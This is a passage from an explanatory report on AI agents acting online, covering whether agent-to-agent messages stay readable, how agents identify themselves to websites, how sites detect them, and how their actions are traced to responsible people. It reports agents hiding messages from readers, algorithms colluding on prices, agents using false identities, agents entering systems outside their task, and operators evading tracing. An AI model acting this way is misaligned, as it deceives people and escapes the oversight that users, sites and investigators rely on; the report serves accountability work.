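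The gain in speed was also smaller than it looked. The documentation for ggwave gives a rate of 8 to 16 characters a second, and a person speaking 150 words a minute says about 15 characters a second. The tones mainly spare the agents from having to produce and recognise speech. If both agents had used an internet connection, they could have exchanged the same text almost instantly. The demonstration did show that someone listening to a call between agents can suddenly become unable to follow it, even when every word is recoverable.

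### Why not just record and decode?

Computers have always communicated in forms that people can't read unaided. When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser and the bank exchange encrypted binary data, and few people find this worrying. When engineers need to know what a program sent, they use software to translate it. By the same reasoning, agents could use whatever format works best, as long as their operators keep recordings and a working decoder.

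However, plain language is slower, as Fu and colleagues' timings show, and it can be ambiguous. In one of their examples, a coding model sends a writing model an instruction about where to insert some text. The instruction doesn't make clear that a certain symbol marks a new section, so the writing model puts the text in the wrong place. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that natural language may not always be enough, and suggest that where safety is critical, people may need to introduce special communication protocols or have agents invent them.

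Decoding may eventually work for internal states too. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes ways to turn a model's unwritten reasoning back into text, and ways to look for signs of deception directly in the numbers that encode it. The paper covers single models, but researchers could try the same methods on states that agents exchange. Schmidt himself told Noema that monitoring is too hard for people alone and will end up with "AI checking AI". If AI systems do most of the reading, it is less obvious why agents should write in a form that suits people.

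Supporters of readability can reply that a decoder recovers the message but not always its meaning or purpose. The code `4417-07-1-R` translates into a claim that the shoes were too small, but the translation doesn't show whether they were, or whether the agent chose that reason because the shop gives free postage for it. The same claim in English could be just as false, so this part of the reply supports keeping the customer's instructions alongside the messages, whatever form the messages take.

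The case for readable communication is much stronger when agents use codes that nobody designed. People defined the structured fields and ggwave's tones, so an investigator can look up what each one means. If models learn a code during training, there is no official key, and any translation is an estimate that an investigator can't check against a readable original. AI monitors don't remove this problem. If agents write in English, a person can check a monitor's judgment by reading a sample of the messages it approved, but if they exchange internal states, that person has to trust the monitor as well as the agents.

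This suggests that the important distinction is between codes people have defined and codes models have learned, and that English is only one acceptable option. A rule based on this distinction would allow GibberLink but not messages made of internal states, at least until decoders become reliable enough for someone to test them. Taken literally, Schmidt's remark implies that people should unplug GibberLink too, but his reason was "We want to be able to watch", and a decoder makes that possible.

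Messages between agents can be readable by people and still be private. An agent that arranges a medical appointment, for example, sends details its user wouldn't want strangers to see. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading the messages while the user, the operators and, if necessary, an investigator have access to the record.

### What readable messages can miss

Even under a strict plain-language rule, people could read every word agents exchange and still miss part of what they communicate. Hammond and colleagues cite research showing that language models can sometimes hide messages in ordinary-looking text.

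Agents may also coordinate without sending any messages. Many German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017, and Hammond and colleagues cite a study that found adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. They say this strongly suggests that the algorithms learned to collude. Each could have done so by reacting to the other's publicly displayed prices. Hammond and colleagues also mention two much simpler pricing bots on Amazon. In 2011, the bots kept responding to each other until both listed a biology textbook at $24 million, even though anyone could read the prices.

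Who could enforce a readability rule depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish between systems that one organisation controls, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. A single organisation can choose the format its agents use. Several organisations could make readable messages a condition of taking part. On the open internet, an operator can refuse messages its staff can't read, but it can't control what other agents send each other. An organisation that controls all its own agents could impose the rule most easily, but it may also have the most to gain from breaking it. Agents can exchange internal states only if someone has access to both models, and such an organisation does.

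## Would agents use a separate or identified channel?

Agent channels and signed requests both depend on coverage, which had to exceed 75% to stop the text worm in the earlier example. Nobody can measure coverage directly, but there is evidence about what agents disclose, what websites support and how automated visitors have treated an older voluntary rule.

### What agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a census, covering 30 widely used agents with public information up to the end of 2025. Twenty-one had no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with AI. Seven published a stable user-agent string and IP addresses that a site could check, while six used strings that looked like ordinary Chrome. Only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests.

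The researchers didn't test the agents, so these figures describe only what is documented. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Thirteen of the products are also platforms on which businesses build their own agents, and those platforms generally leave disclosure to the business. Some of the 21 may therefore disclose more in practice than their documentation shows.

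In the same index, 20 of the 30 agents supported MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools. Developers were evidently willing to adopt a shared standard that let their agents do more, but they were much slower to adopt one that only identified those agents to websites.

Signing has spread since then. In February 2026 Fingerprint, a company that sells visitor identification, launched a scheme for recognising authorised agents. Its participants included OpenAI, Manus, Amazon's AgentCore, Browserbase and Anchor Browser, according to Help Net Security's *Fingerprint enables enterprises to tell trusted AI agents apart from bots* (2026). Fingerprint claims to detect authorised agents with "100% certainty", but that claim does not cover agents outside the scheme. Google signs only some requests from some of its agents. It still tells sites to rely mainly on older checks, according to Search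 Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests*.

The personal agents of autumn 2026 identified themselves less readily. Brent Maynard of Akamai, which sells bot detection, calls Muse and Instinct silent agents. OpenAI's Dots sign their requests from the cloud, but not when they work through the customer's own computer. OpenAI suggests trying the customer's computer if a website blocks the cloud browser. Poppy gives Muse a way to identify itself, but only at sites that support it.

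### Few websites are ready for them

In April 2026 Cloudflare checked the 200,000 most visited domains, excluding those, such as ad servers, that agents have no reason to visit. Cloudflare's *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?* concludes that the web is "not very" ready. According to webhosting.today (2026), 78% of the sites had a robots.txt file, but only 4% used it to state preferences about AI. Fewer than 15 sites published either an MCP Server Card or an API catalogue, two kinds of file that describe a site's interfaces to agents.

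A site can run an interface without advertising it in this way, so the scan probably missed some. The scan also came before Shopify enabled Poppy for all its merchants, which gave far more than 15 shops an interface for agents. Websites may continue to adopt such interfaces this way, with one platform deciding for all its customers.

There is no comparable count of sites that check signatures. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear write in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind Cloudflare's network. Cloudflare can check signatures for those sites, but their owners may not treat signed visitors any differently.

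PYMNTS reports that 23% of merchants can clearly identify AI-driven traffic, but the article doesn't say how many merchants took part, what the survey asked them or whether anyone checked their answers, which weakens the figure as evidence. In Akamai's data from its own network, commerce customers monitored more than 90% of AI bot activity without acting on it, and allowed about three-quarters of the rest without restriction. These businesses already pay for bot detection, so other shops are probably doing even less. In 2026, an agent would have gained nothing by identifying itself to most shops.

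### What robots.txt shows about voluntary rules

Websites have used robots.txt for thirty years, which makes it the best available test of whether automated visitors follow rules that nobody enforces. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock et al., 2025) compared how bots responded to instructions ranging from a request to slow down to a ban on the whole site. Bots complied less as the instructions became stricter. Crawlers that collect data for search marketing complied most, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers.

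Companies' public statements did not reliably predict whether their crawlers would comply. Perplexity's crawler complied fairly often, although the company had said it would not respect the file, while BrightEdge's crawler complied little, despite the company's promise to do so.

Other studies reach broadly similar conclusions. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one that found moderate compliance with robots.txt by AI bots and another that found the major AI companies' crawlers generally respected it. But most of this research concerns crawlers. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) says, in a review of earlier work, that agents carrying out tasks on websites often ignore robots.txt, even though many AI crawlers follow it.

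For agents, the effect of strictness is probably the most useful finding. It suggests that operators might accept a rule that agents identify themselves, since this is a small burden, but would ignore the same rule if sites used it to keep agents out.

### Agents under false names

A site that welcomes a well-known agent also attracts impostors. Fingerprint reports that scrapers pose as ChatGPT's page fetcher because site owners don't want to block the real one. It cites a warning from Radware, another security company, that the ways some leading AI providers identify their agents are "trivial to spoof". Both companies sell protection, and Fingerprint doesn't say how common the impostors are. But any site that trusts a name anyone can copy is vulnerable to them.

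Impersonation also distorts the compliance studies, since an impostor's violations can count against the company whose name it uses. One of the studies cited in *Is Misinformation More Open?* attributes some of the apparent non-compliance to impersonation. Honest operators therefore have a reason to sign, because a signature lets a site block the impostor without blocking the real agent.

The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that agents under test had used false identities with a real person. This gives websites a reason to rely on a signature added by the operator's software rather than on what an agent says about itself.

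### Who gains when an agent identifies itself

Services have the most to gain from agents using a separate or identified channel. Cloudflare lists 14 problems that agents cause, such as disputed purchases and heavy server use, and argues that nearly all of them fall on websites (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). But operators would have to label their agents, and services have not made that attractive.

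TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's data to estimate that sites blocked about 37% of crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14% a year earlier. The estimate is probably too high because it includes a whole family of error codes, including the one for missing pages. SEOmator's *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026) counts only explicit refusals and finds that sites refused about one in six requests from AI bots in October. These figures mostly describe crawlers, but an operator deciding whether to label its agents can see that sites are refusing more of the bots they recognise.

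As an example with invented numbers, suppose an operator earns $1 for each errand its agent completes. Without a label, the agent completes 90 of 100 errands, because sites detect and block it on the other 10. Only 70 of the 100 sites admit labelled agents, but those sites offer them a cheaper route that saves the operator 20 cents per errand.

| Operator's policy | Errands completed | Earnings |
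|---|---|---|
| Never label the agent | 90 | $90 |
| Always label it | 70 | $84 |
| Label it only where labelled agents are welcome | 97 | $111 |

Always labelling the agent would be better for the operator than never labelling it if more than 75 sites admitted labelled agents, or if sites got better at detection, so that the unlabelled agent completed only 80 errands. But the operator does best by labelling selectively. If many operators did this, most agents would be labelled at sites that welcome agents, and few would be at sites that refuse them. The table leaves out a legal risk of selective labelling, which is that an agent that returns unlabelled after a refusal looks more like an intruder.

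Users mostly want the errand done and may never find out whether their agent signs its requests. Bryan Becker of Cloudflare argues that agents that follow the rules therefore need more access. Otherwise, he told Biometric Update, "another agent will come along that just doesn't follow the rules", and people will use that one. Cloudflare has an interest in this argument, since by its own count nearly 80% of leading AI companies are its customers. It also hasn't shown that users are switching agents for this reason. But users have a clear incentive to switch, especially if the rival agent costs the same.

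Maynard expects users to change shops instead, because a customer whose agent can't buy something will go to a site that works. Both predictions could be right for different services. Buying shoes from another shop is easy, so a small shop that refuses agents may lose the sale. Moving to another bank is much harder, and a customer may prefer to find an agent that can get into her current one. Banks therefore risk losing less business than shops do when they refuse agents, but are more likely to push customers towards silent agents.

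### What could make identification worthwhile

The obvious rewards for using an identified channel are lower costs and higher limits, and avoiding accidental blocks may be just as valuable. Maynard cites a TechCrunch report that lists eBay, Adidas and Pizza Hut among the sites where users say their agents were refused. In some of these cases, ordinary anti-bot software had reacted to automated behaviour, and nobody had decided to exclude the agent. A shop that wants the sale could let signed agents past that software.

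Cloudflare recommends that most sites allow the bots and agents it has verified. It also plans to require operators to show that they act against abusive users before it grants them this status. This requirement should make sites more willing to admit verified agents, but it would make verification more work for operators.

Protection from losses could be a stronger incentive. Tiago Sada of Tools for Humanity, which makes a digital proof that its holder is a real person, says that 3-D Secure, an extra check on online card payments, has become mainly a way to shift liability. He means this as a criticism, but shifting liability can encourage people to use a system. If a bank covered mistaken payments by an agent only if the agent had identified itself, its customers would have a reason to choose agents that do. The terms that JPMorgan and Wells Fargo have published offer no such protection.

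A service could also learn less about each agent. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system to the IETF that would let a site separate wanted from unwanted bots, and limit how much they do, without tying each request to a particular sender. This might make it harder for a shop to single out a competitor's agent, which would address one of the main objections to identification, but it would also make requests harder to trace.

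Services could also charge agents for access. *terms.txt* (2026) proposes a protocol that combines a site's consent with compensation. A site that earns money from agents' visits has less reason to turn them away, but agents' operators would weigh the price against the consequences of not identifying their agents.

### Detecting agents that don't identify themselves

If agents won't identify themselves, a service can try to recognise them from their technical traits and behaviour. Independent researchers have had impressive results with this in the laboratory.

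In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven agents and 56 students book flights, shop and write forum posts on a website built for the experiment. They then trained a classifier to tell the visitors apart. Using behaviour alone, it achieved an F1 score above 0.99. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses cases or raises false alarms.

That test used the same three tasks the researchers had trained the classifier on. When they trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding information about each visitor's browser brought it back above 0.93. That score may overstate how well the classifier works, because the students used their own computers, and none happened to have a browser that looked the same as an agent's.

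*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with six agents and 30 people. The classifier identified every visitor correctly from a complete session. After three requests, its F1 score was a little over 0.6, so a site that has to decide quickly would make many more mistakes. The researchers didn't test newer versions of the agents or agents that were trying to avoid detection.

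Fayolle and colleagues looked for traits that a site could see in a single request. In tests between January and May 2026, they could distinguish all six of their agents from people and from each other. But some of those agents got past every common defence the researchers tried, so standard products weren't making good use of the information available to detect agents. Tools meant to disguise an agent often made it easier to recognise. Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they turned on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots. Only one of the seven agents, Manus, couldn't complete the tasks, probably because it identified itself. They didn't test Cloudflare's paid products.

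All these tests used agents that the researchers had chosen in advance. They also included too few people to show how often a detector would wrongly flag someone on a busy website. Kang and colleagues' classifier misclassified none of the 30 people in its test, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be almost 10%. People who use screen readers or other assistive software may also behave quite differently from students.

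These results may not last. Fullstory, which sells software for analysing visitors' behaviour, calls this kind of detection "perishable" because agents look more like people with each release. Wang and colleagues also expect an arms race.

### A good detector can still flag mostly people

Even a small error rate causes trouble when agents are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of agents and wrongly flags 2% of people. The table shows the results for 10,000 visits to a site.

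| | 1,000 visits by agents | 100 visits by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged | 950 | 95 |
| People flagged | 180 | 198 |
| All flagged visits | 1,130 | 293 |
| Share of flagged visits that are people | 16% | 68% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but in the second there are many more people to flag by mistake. For people to make up only about a tenth of the flagged visits there, the detector could wrongly flag only about one person in a thousand.

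The second case is probably closer to what most sites faced in 2025. The security firm HUMAN, which sells detection, found that agent traffic grew by 7,851% in a year, according to Fortune (2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports from the same data that agents were still a tiny share of the total. The share also varies between sites, since more than 95% of the AI-driven traffic HUMAN saw was in retail, media and travel.

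Wider use of labels would make this problem worse. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 agents in the first case identify themselves. The detector then has to find the 100 silent agents among 9,000 people. It flags 95 agents and 180 people, so people's share of flagged visits rises from 16% to 65%. The agents that remain silent may also be the hardest to recognise. Detection is therefore a poor way to find the last unidentified agents, even if it encourages some operators to identify theirs.

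A shop's response to a flag matters as much as the flag's accuracy. A shop that blocks every flagged visitor may turn away more customers than agents, while one that only asks them to confirm a payment on their phone delays a wrongly flagged customer by a few seconds. Maynard recommends letting suspected agents browse and checking them more carefully when they try to buy something. His employer sells the tools to do this, but the arithmetic supports his recommendation.

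### Which agents are likely to take part

Agents that large companies run in the cloud seem most likely to use an identified channel. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines a "signed agent" as one whose hosting platform signs its requests, so one platform can identify every agent it hosts. PPC Land reports HUMAN's finding that a handful of companies account for most AI-driven traffic, so decisions by a few companies could quickly increase the share of agents that are identified. These companies also want partnerships with shops and have reputations to protect. But they will probably identify their agents consistently only if most of the sites they visit admit them, the identified route is cheaper or allows more, and agents that don't identify themselves face a real risk of being blocked.

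Agents that businesses use with their regular suppliers are also good candidates, because the supplier can make identification a condition of the contract. All six agents in the index that supported A2A, the protocol for communication between agents, were products for businesses.

Agents that run in a customer's own browser are less likely to take part. Wang and colleagues list OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet among the agents that don't use Web Bot Auth. Signing is also harder for them, since an operator can't safely put a shared private key on every customer's computer. Open-source agents are even harder to cover, because anyone can remove the label. Staufer and colleagues note that Browser Use, one of the best known, is marketed as browsing "like a human". Fraudsters have no reason to sign except to gain trust that they can abuse.

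Uptake will also depend on the kind of service. Shops and airlines want the sale and can offer identified agents a smoother checkout. Most of the large banks that set limits on agents in October 2026 offer them read-only access at best, so identifying an agent wouldn't help a customer who wants it to pay a bill.

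## Can an agent's action be traced to a person who answers for it?

Even when an agent identifies itself, a service may be unable to tell who is responsible for what it does. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes a hypothetical traveller, Sarah, who gives her household's AI assistant the login for her frequent-flyer account so that it can watch fares. One night the assistant spends 120,000 of her miles on a booking she didn't authorize. Her husband, Tom, may have asked it about a flight, or someone may have hijacked the account. The airline can confirm that the miles are gone, but not who made the booking. Indicio sells digital credentials, so it has a commercial interest in the story, but the problem it describes is real. Even if the assistant had signed every request, the airline would know only which company's assistant had made the booking.

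A perfect record wouldn't settle who should bear the loss either. Suppose the assistant's logs showed that Tom had asked whether they could get to Lisbon in May, and that the agent treated his question as an instruction to book. The airline could trace the booking to Tom, but Tom, Sarah and the company that runs the assistant could each argue that somebody else should pay. Who is responsible would depend on the law and on the terms each party had accepted.

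### What each party can see

Suppose Sarah's assistant comes from a start-up that rents its AI model from a larger company. The table shows what each party could normally log about the booking.

| Party | What it can log | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| User (Sarah's household) | The instructions, and whatever the app reports | Most of what the agent read and did along the way |
| Agent operator (the start-up) | The household's account, the instructions and the agent's steps | What the airline did with the requests |
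| Model vendor | The text sent to the model, its reply, the time and the start-up's account | What the agent then did, and which household it was for, unless the start-up passes this on |
| Service (the airline) | The login, the requests, the time and the IP address | Who gave the instruction, and whose model chose the action |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a gap between parties that each hold half of the evidence. The airline knows what happened but not where to look for the cause. The model vendor has detailed logs but can't quickly match an outside complaint to the right session among the many it was running at the time. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, nothing in the traffic identified OpenAI, and the connection emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations met.

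Human attackers are hard to trace for the same reasons, as Chocron and colleagues acknowledge. Investigators can already follow a trail from company to company with the help of the courts. But each case needs a separate investigation, and agents can cause incidents much faster than people can investigate them.

An action can also become untraceable inside a single company. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an opinion piece by someone who tested an office assistant, imagines an employee called Emily who asks for access to a dashboard. If the assistant works through a shared administrator account, the log shows that the account granted the access, but not that Emily asked for it or whether anybody approved it. OAuth's Token Exchange extension would record both Emily and the assistant. But a recorded approval doesn't prove that a person approved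 the request if the assistant can press the approve button itself, so the piece recommends that risky requests require something the assistant can't produce, such as a fingerprint.

### Binding an agent to someone

Chan and colleagues use the term identity binding for linking an agent, or its actions, to a legal person, which can be a human or a company. The person's identity is checked and then attached to the agent. They compare this to car registration. Other drivers can see a number plate but not the owner's name, which the authorities can look up after an accident.

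The person linked to an agent's identification number may not be the only one responsible. If an employee's agent signs a bad contract, the manager who reviewed it and the company that employs them both may share the blame. Chan and colleagues also want a way to bind agents to parties other than their users, such as an insurer that has agreed to cover an agent's mistakes. Ordinary logins don't record such a party, and many don't lead to a legal person at all. For example, a forum account may identify its holder only by a nickname.

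One way to keep names private is to have a trusted intermediary hold them. The intermediary would check Sarah's identity once and give her agent a signed, numbered certificate. The airline would see only the number. If the booking turned out to be fraudulent, the airline could take its evidence to the intermediary, which would disclose Sarah's name if the rules allowed.

The airline could verify a signed certificate itself, much as websites verify signed requests, and contact the intermediary only about disputes and cancelled certificates. This would weaken Indicio's objection that a company running a central list of agents would see every booking Sarah makes, could charge for each check, and would take her agent offline whenever its service went down. The intermediary would still be an attractive target for thieves, and somebody would have to decide who may ask it for names.

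An agent ID identifies a running agent rather than a person. Chan and colleagues compare it to the number a computer gives each running program. Certificates attached to the ID might state what data the agent collects or how much it may do without asking. With an agent ID but no identity binding, the airline could block one misbehaving agent without blocking every customer of the start-up, but it couldn't find the person behind the agent.

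### When agents hire other agents

Suppose Sarah tells her agent to arrange a weekend away for up to $600. Her agent creates a helper to find a hotel, and the helper passes the booking to another company's agent, which reserves a room in the wrong city. The hotel sees only the last agent. To get back to Sarah, each agent's record has to name the one that gave it the job:

| Agent | Acting for | May do | May pass the job on? |
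|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah's agent | Sarah | Arrange a trip, up to $600 | Yes |
| Helper | Sarah's agent | Find and book a hotel, up to $300 | Yes |
| Booking agent | Helper | Book one room in Lisbon, up to $300 | No |

If the helper leaves no record, the booking can be traced from the hotel only as far as the booking agent's company. When all three records survive, they also show where the mistake happened. The booking agent had permission to book a room in Lisbon, so booking one in Porto was its error, not Sarah's.

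Governments are interested in records like these because agents have begun to deal with public services. Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do* reports on a November webinar in which Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank said every grant of authority should record details including the person it serves, the permitted acts, their limits and whether the holder may delegate further. She rated existing systems "strong" at authenticating the person who approves an action, but only "partial" at establishing whom an agent acts for. She said systems for confirming that a particular action falls within the agent's authority were still "to be built". Identity systems are therefore most advanced at identifying the person, which Sarah's airline could already do because it knew whose account it was.

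### Trusted Agent Delegation

On 5 November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, the company behind the World ID credential, proposed the Trusted Agent Delegation framework. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) presents it as a collaborative way to identify, allow and manage automated traffic. According to Rijo, it starts from the principle that an agent acting between a user and a site shouldn't change their business relationship or what each is responsible for. The proposal mainly covers agents that run on an operator's computers and treats those on the user's device separately.

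Sites would ask for more or less identification depending on the risk. At the lowest of four tiers, "nothing", users provide no identifier. The "session" tier connects the requests one running agent makes during one visit. The "account" tier uses a stable identifier from the operator or a third party to connect a user's visits over time. The "unique" tier uses a third party's identifier that stays the same everywhere, such as a government ID or a proof that the holder is a real and distinct person.

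Cloudflare's example of Ezra, the human assistant with four clients, shows what a site gains at each tier. Suppose one client disputes a purchase Ezra made at a shop, and another uses her to guess passwords at a bank. The table applies Biometric Update's account of the tiers to both problems.

| Tier | What the site knows | What the shop can do | What the bank can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | That Ezra came | Accept the loss or refuse Ezra's orders | Ban Ezra, which locks out all four clients |
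| Session | Which requests belong to the same errand | Hold any other orders from that errand | Stop that errand, though the client can send Ezra again |
| Account | Which errands were for the same client | See whether this client often disputes orders | Bar one client and keep serving the other three |
| Unique | That this is the same person everywhere | Recognise the client even if he hires another assistant | Keep him out even if he opens a new account |

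Most of the practical benefit comes at the account tier, where the bank no longer has to punish three innocent clients. The unique tier mainly helps against people who keep returning under new identities. At this tier, a proof of personhood can show the site that two visitors are the same person without revealing who that person is.

None of the tiers would prove that the client had approved the disputed purchase. Even at the unique tier, the shop would need a record of delegation or approval to show that.

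The framework also requires operators to act against users whom sites report as abusive, much as email providers act on reports of spam. The site might then never need the user's name, since the operator knows which customer to suspend. How well this works depends on how willing the operator is to suspend paying customers.

A Cloudflare feature in early access already does some of this. It lets a site see whether a personal agent made a particular login request, and block one account through a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for the account. The bank could use it to stop one client's agent without banning the operator, but it works only if the user has an account at that site.

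Both proposers stand to gain from the framework. World ID is one of the credentials that would qualify for the unique tier, and Tools for Humanity says it has more than 40 million users, nearly 20 million of them verified in person. Cloudflare sells the controls that sites would use to enforce the tiers, and it plans to sell to the agents' side too. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* describes a Cloudflare wallet from which agents could pay for what they use, and a readable name by which a merchant could identify the account an agent acts for. Cloudflare says that agents may choose whether to declare an identity, but that businesses may insist on it.

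In the framework's favor, it leaves room for other companies' identifiers, and the proposers plan to take the problems to the IETF, where competitors can object. But Rijo notes that the coalition behind it had not named its members, and the proposers gave no timetable.

### Searching the model vendor's logs

Trusted Agent Delegation helps only with agents whose operators take part. Chocron and colleagues try to trace an agent whose operator has disclosed nothing. Their method relies on vendors' logs. Many capable agents send what they read to a model on a vendor's servers, and the vendor logs it under an account.

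Suppose an unidentified agent floods a shop's support line with refund claims. The shop reports it to an organisation with the authority to investigate, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The investigators reply to one of the agent's messages and include a unique reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent passes the message to its model to generate a reply, and the code is recorded in the model vendor's log. The investigators then ask each participating vendor to search its logs for the code, over a short period around the time of the message. A vendor that finds it can warn or suspend the account, or disclose the account holder's identity if the law requires it. The investigators don't see anyone else's sessions, and ordinary operators don't have to register in advance.

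An exact code can be lost if a phone agent's speech recognition mishears it or a browsing agent omits it when summarising the page. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers made of several ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and manner of speaking. Many conversations have one of these features, but few have a particular combination of them at a particular time. The vendor uses a classifier to look for the combination and counts a session as a match if the classifier finds enough of the features.

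When the operator wasn't trying to avoid the search, the researchers recovered every exact code they had put into a conversation or planted in a server's response during a hacking exercise. Codes on web pages were harder to recover. When a language model extracted a page's content first, the eight most durable visible codes each survived more than 60% of the time.

The results for combinations of five features were as follows.

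| Setting | Test material | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 200,000 synthetic conversations, about 180,000 of them unmarked | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 10,000 pages for adding markers, and about 200,000 unmarked pages | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 15 challenges, with 150 unmarked sessions to measure false matches | 96.4% | 3.6% |

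If 10,000 unrelated sessions were active when the vendor searched, these rates would produce about 150 innocent conversations, or more than 1,000 innocent web sessions, alongside the right one. A stricter setting for conversations cut the false-match rate to 0.2%, or about 20 sessions, but found only 79% of the marked ones. The vendor gets a ranked list that staff can review, which is far better than searching everything but hardly enough to justify suspending an account automatically.

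Repeating the search with a second marker would help. If investigators could place two different markers in the same long conversation, and the errors were independent, only two or three of the 10,000 unrelated sessions would match both times, while the right one would match both times about 93% of the time. But the errors may not be independent, because a conversation that happens to resemble one marker may also resemble the next.

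Chocron and colleagues also tested operators who tried to evade the search. In the harder of two tests at the same settings, the vendor still found 93.9% of marked web pages and 71.4% of marked hacking sessions, but only 19.2% of marked conversations. With nine features instead of five, it found 84.7% of marked conversations. In that test, evasion also removed 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers from the messages, details an agent may need to do its job.

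These were laboratory tests, and no commercial vendor searched its real logs. In the web and hacking tests, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, so the detector may have found them partly because they contained more text. With only 150 unmarked hacking sessions, one extra false match would raise the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points.

The method can't trace an agent that runs a model on its operator's own computers, and it requires honest vendors that keep logs and agree to search them. Investigators also have to get the agent to read a marker. That is easy if the agent answers messages, but otherwise they have to guess where it will go next. If the agent visited only once and has already left, they would need some unique text that it happened to read. In Sarah's case, the booking reference on the airline's confirmation page might work.

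Even a correct match leads only to an account with the model vendor. For Sarah's assistant, that account belongs to the start-up, which would have to search its own records to find the household. A fraudster may have opened an account under a false name. Log search therefore complements identity binding but doesn't replace it, because somebody still has to know who holds the account.

### The Medicare portal

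Linking an agent to a system it has entered can take weeks. An OpenAI agent accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

The first delay, between the access and the discovery, lasted at least 44 days and perhaps as many as 74. A signed request could have shortened it a great deal if the portal's staff had noticed that something was wrong, because they would have known whom to contact on the first day. A signature identifies the source of a request but doesn't show that the request needs attention, and staff at a busy portal won't investigate every signed request. The signature might also have been missing, because operators usually add signatures on the route they expect an agent's traffic to take. If an agent gets out another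 way, its requests may be unsigned.

A log search would have helped only if the Australian side had noticed the access before OpenAI did. An alarm at OpenAI that went off whenever an agent contacted a system outside its task might have helped more.

The second delay, between the discovery and the notice, lasted between 10 and 40 days. Better identification would probably not have shortened it much, because OpenAI already knew that the agent was its own. The company may have needed time to establish what the agent had done. A deadline for telling the affected party would have limited this delay. Under a 72-hour rule, for example, the government would have heard by 3 September even if OpenAI had made the discovery on 31 August.

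### What identification costs users

Methods that help a bank find a fraudster can also help companies and governments follow people who have done nothing wrong. The most common problem is linkability, the ability to connect a person's activities in different places. If Sarah's agent shows the same key to an airline, a pharmacy and a debt adviser, they can combine their records even if none of them knows her name. Once one of them learns it, the others can too. Indicio objects to giving each agent its own key because sites could then track where Sarah and Tom travel.

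Poppy avoids part of this by giving each company a different identifier for the same user. An account-tier identifier could work the same way, because a bank can bar one of Ezra's clients without recognising him at the pharmacy. The unique tier is much harder to reconcile with privacy if its identifier stays the same everywhere. Biometric Update makes the same point about persistent identifiers.

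If an intermediary holds the records linking millions of agents' numbers to people's names, a single break-in could also expose them all. A leak of an agent operator's logs may be worse, because they contain what people asked for in their own words.

People may also say less if they think somebody could unseal their names later. Someone might use an agent to ask a forum about leaving a violent partner, or to send documents to a journalist. Limiting lookups to authorised parties won't reassure the first person if the partner is a police officer, or the second if the documents concern the government. Log search raises the same worry, since an authority that can trace a scammer's agent could also place a marker where a dissident's agent will read it. Chocron and colleagues recommend that vendors accept requests only from authorised parties, keep records of them and review each match before acting.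 How well those rules protect people depends on how trustworthy the vendor and the legal system around it are.

Complete anonymity for every agent can't be the answer either. Chan and colleagues point out that anonymity lets one person pose as many, for example to swing an online vote. Agents make this easier, because one person can run a thousand of them. To stop this, a site only needs to know that each vote comes from a different person, not the voters' names.

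### Proving a fact without giving a name

Some credentials prove a single fact of this kind and reveal nothing else. Cloudflare is developing one called Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, with the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*, it would work roughly like this:

1. A site that has good reason to believe Sarah is a person issues anonymous tokens to her browser.
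2. Later, another site asks for evidence that a person is involved.
3. The browser hands over a token.
4. The second site accepts the token without learning who Sarah is or where she has been.

According to the article, Cloudflare's announcement didn't clearly explain how this works, and there was no launch date. But older anonymous tokens achieve something similar with a blind signature, in which the issuer signs a number without seeing it. In a toy version with small numbers, every result is the remainder after dividing by 33. The issuer signs a number by raising it to a secret power, 7, and tells everyone that they can check a signature by cubing it.

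1. Sarah's browser picks a token number, 5, and a random number to disguise it, 2. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to the issuer.
2. The issuer knows Sarah and agrees to sign. It raises 7 to its secret power of 7, which leaves 28, and sends this back.
3. The browser divides 28 by 2 to remove the disguise and gets 14, the issuer's signature on 5.
4. The browser or agent gives the shop both numbers, 5 and 14. The shop cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5. The numbers match, so the token is genuine.

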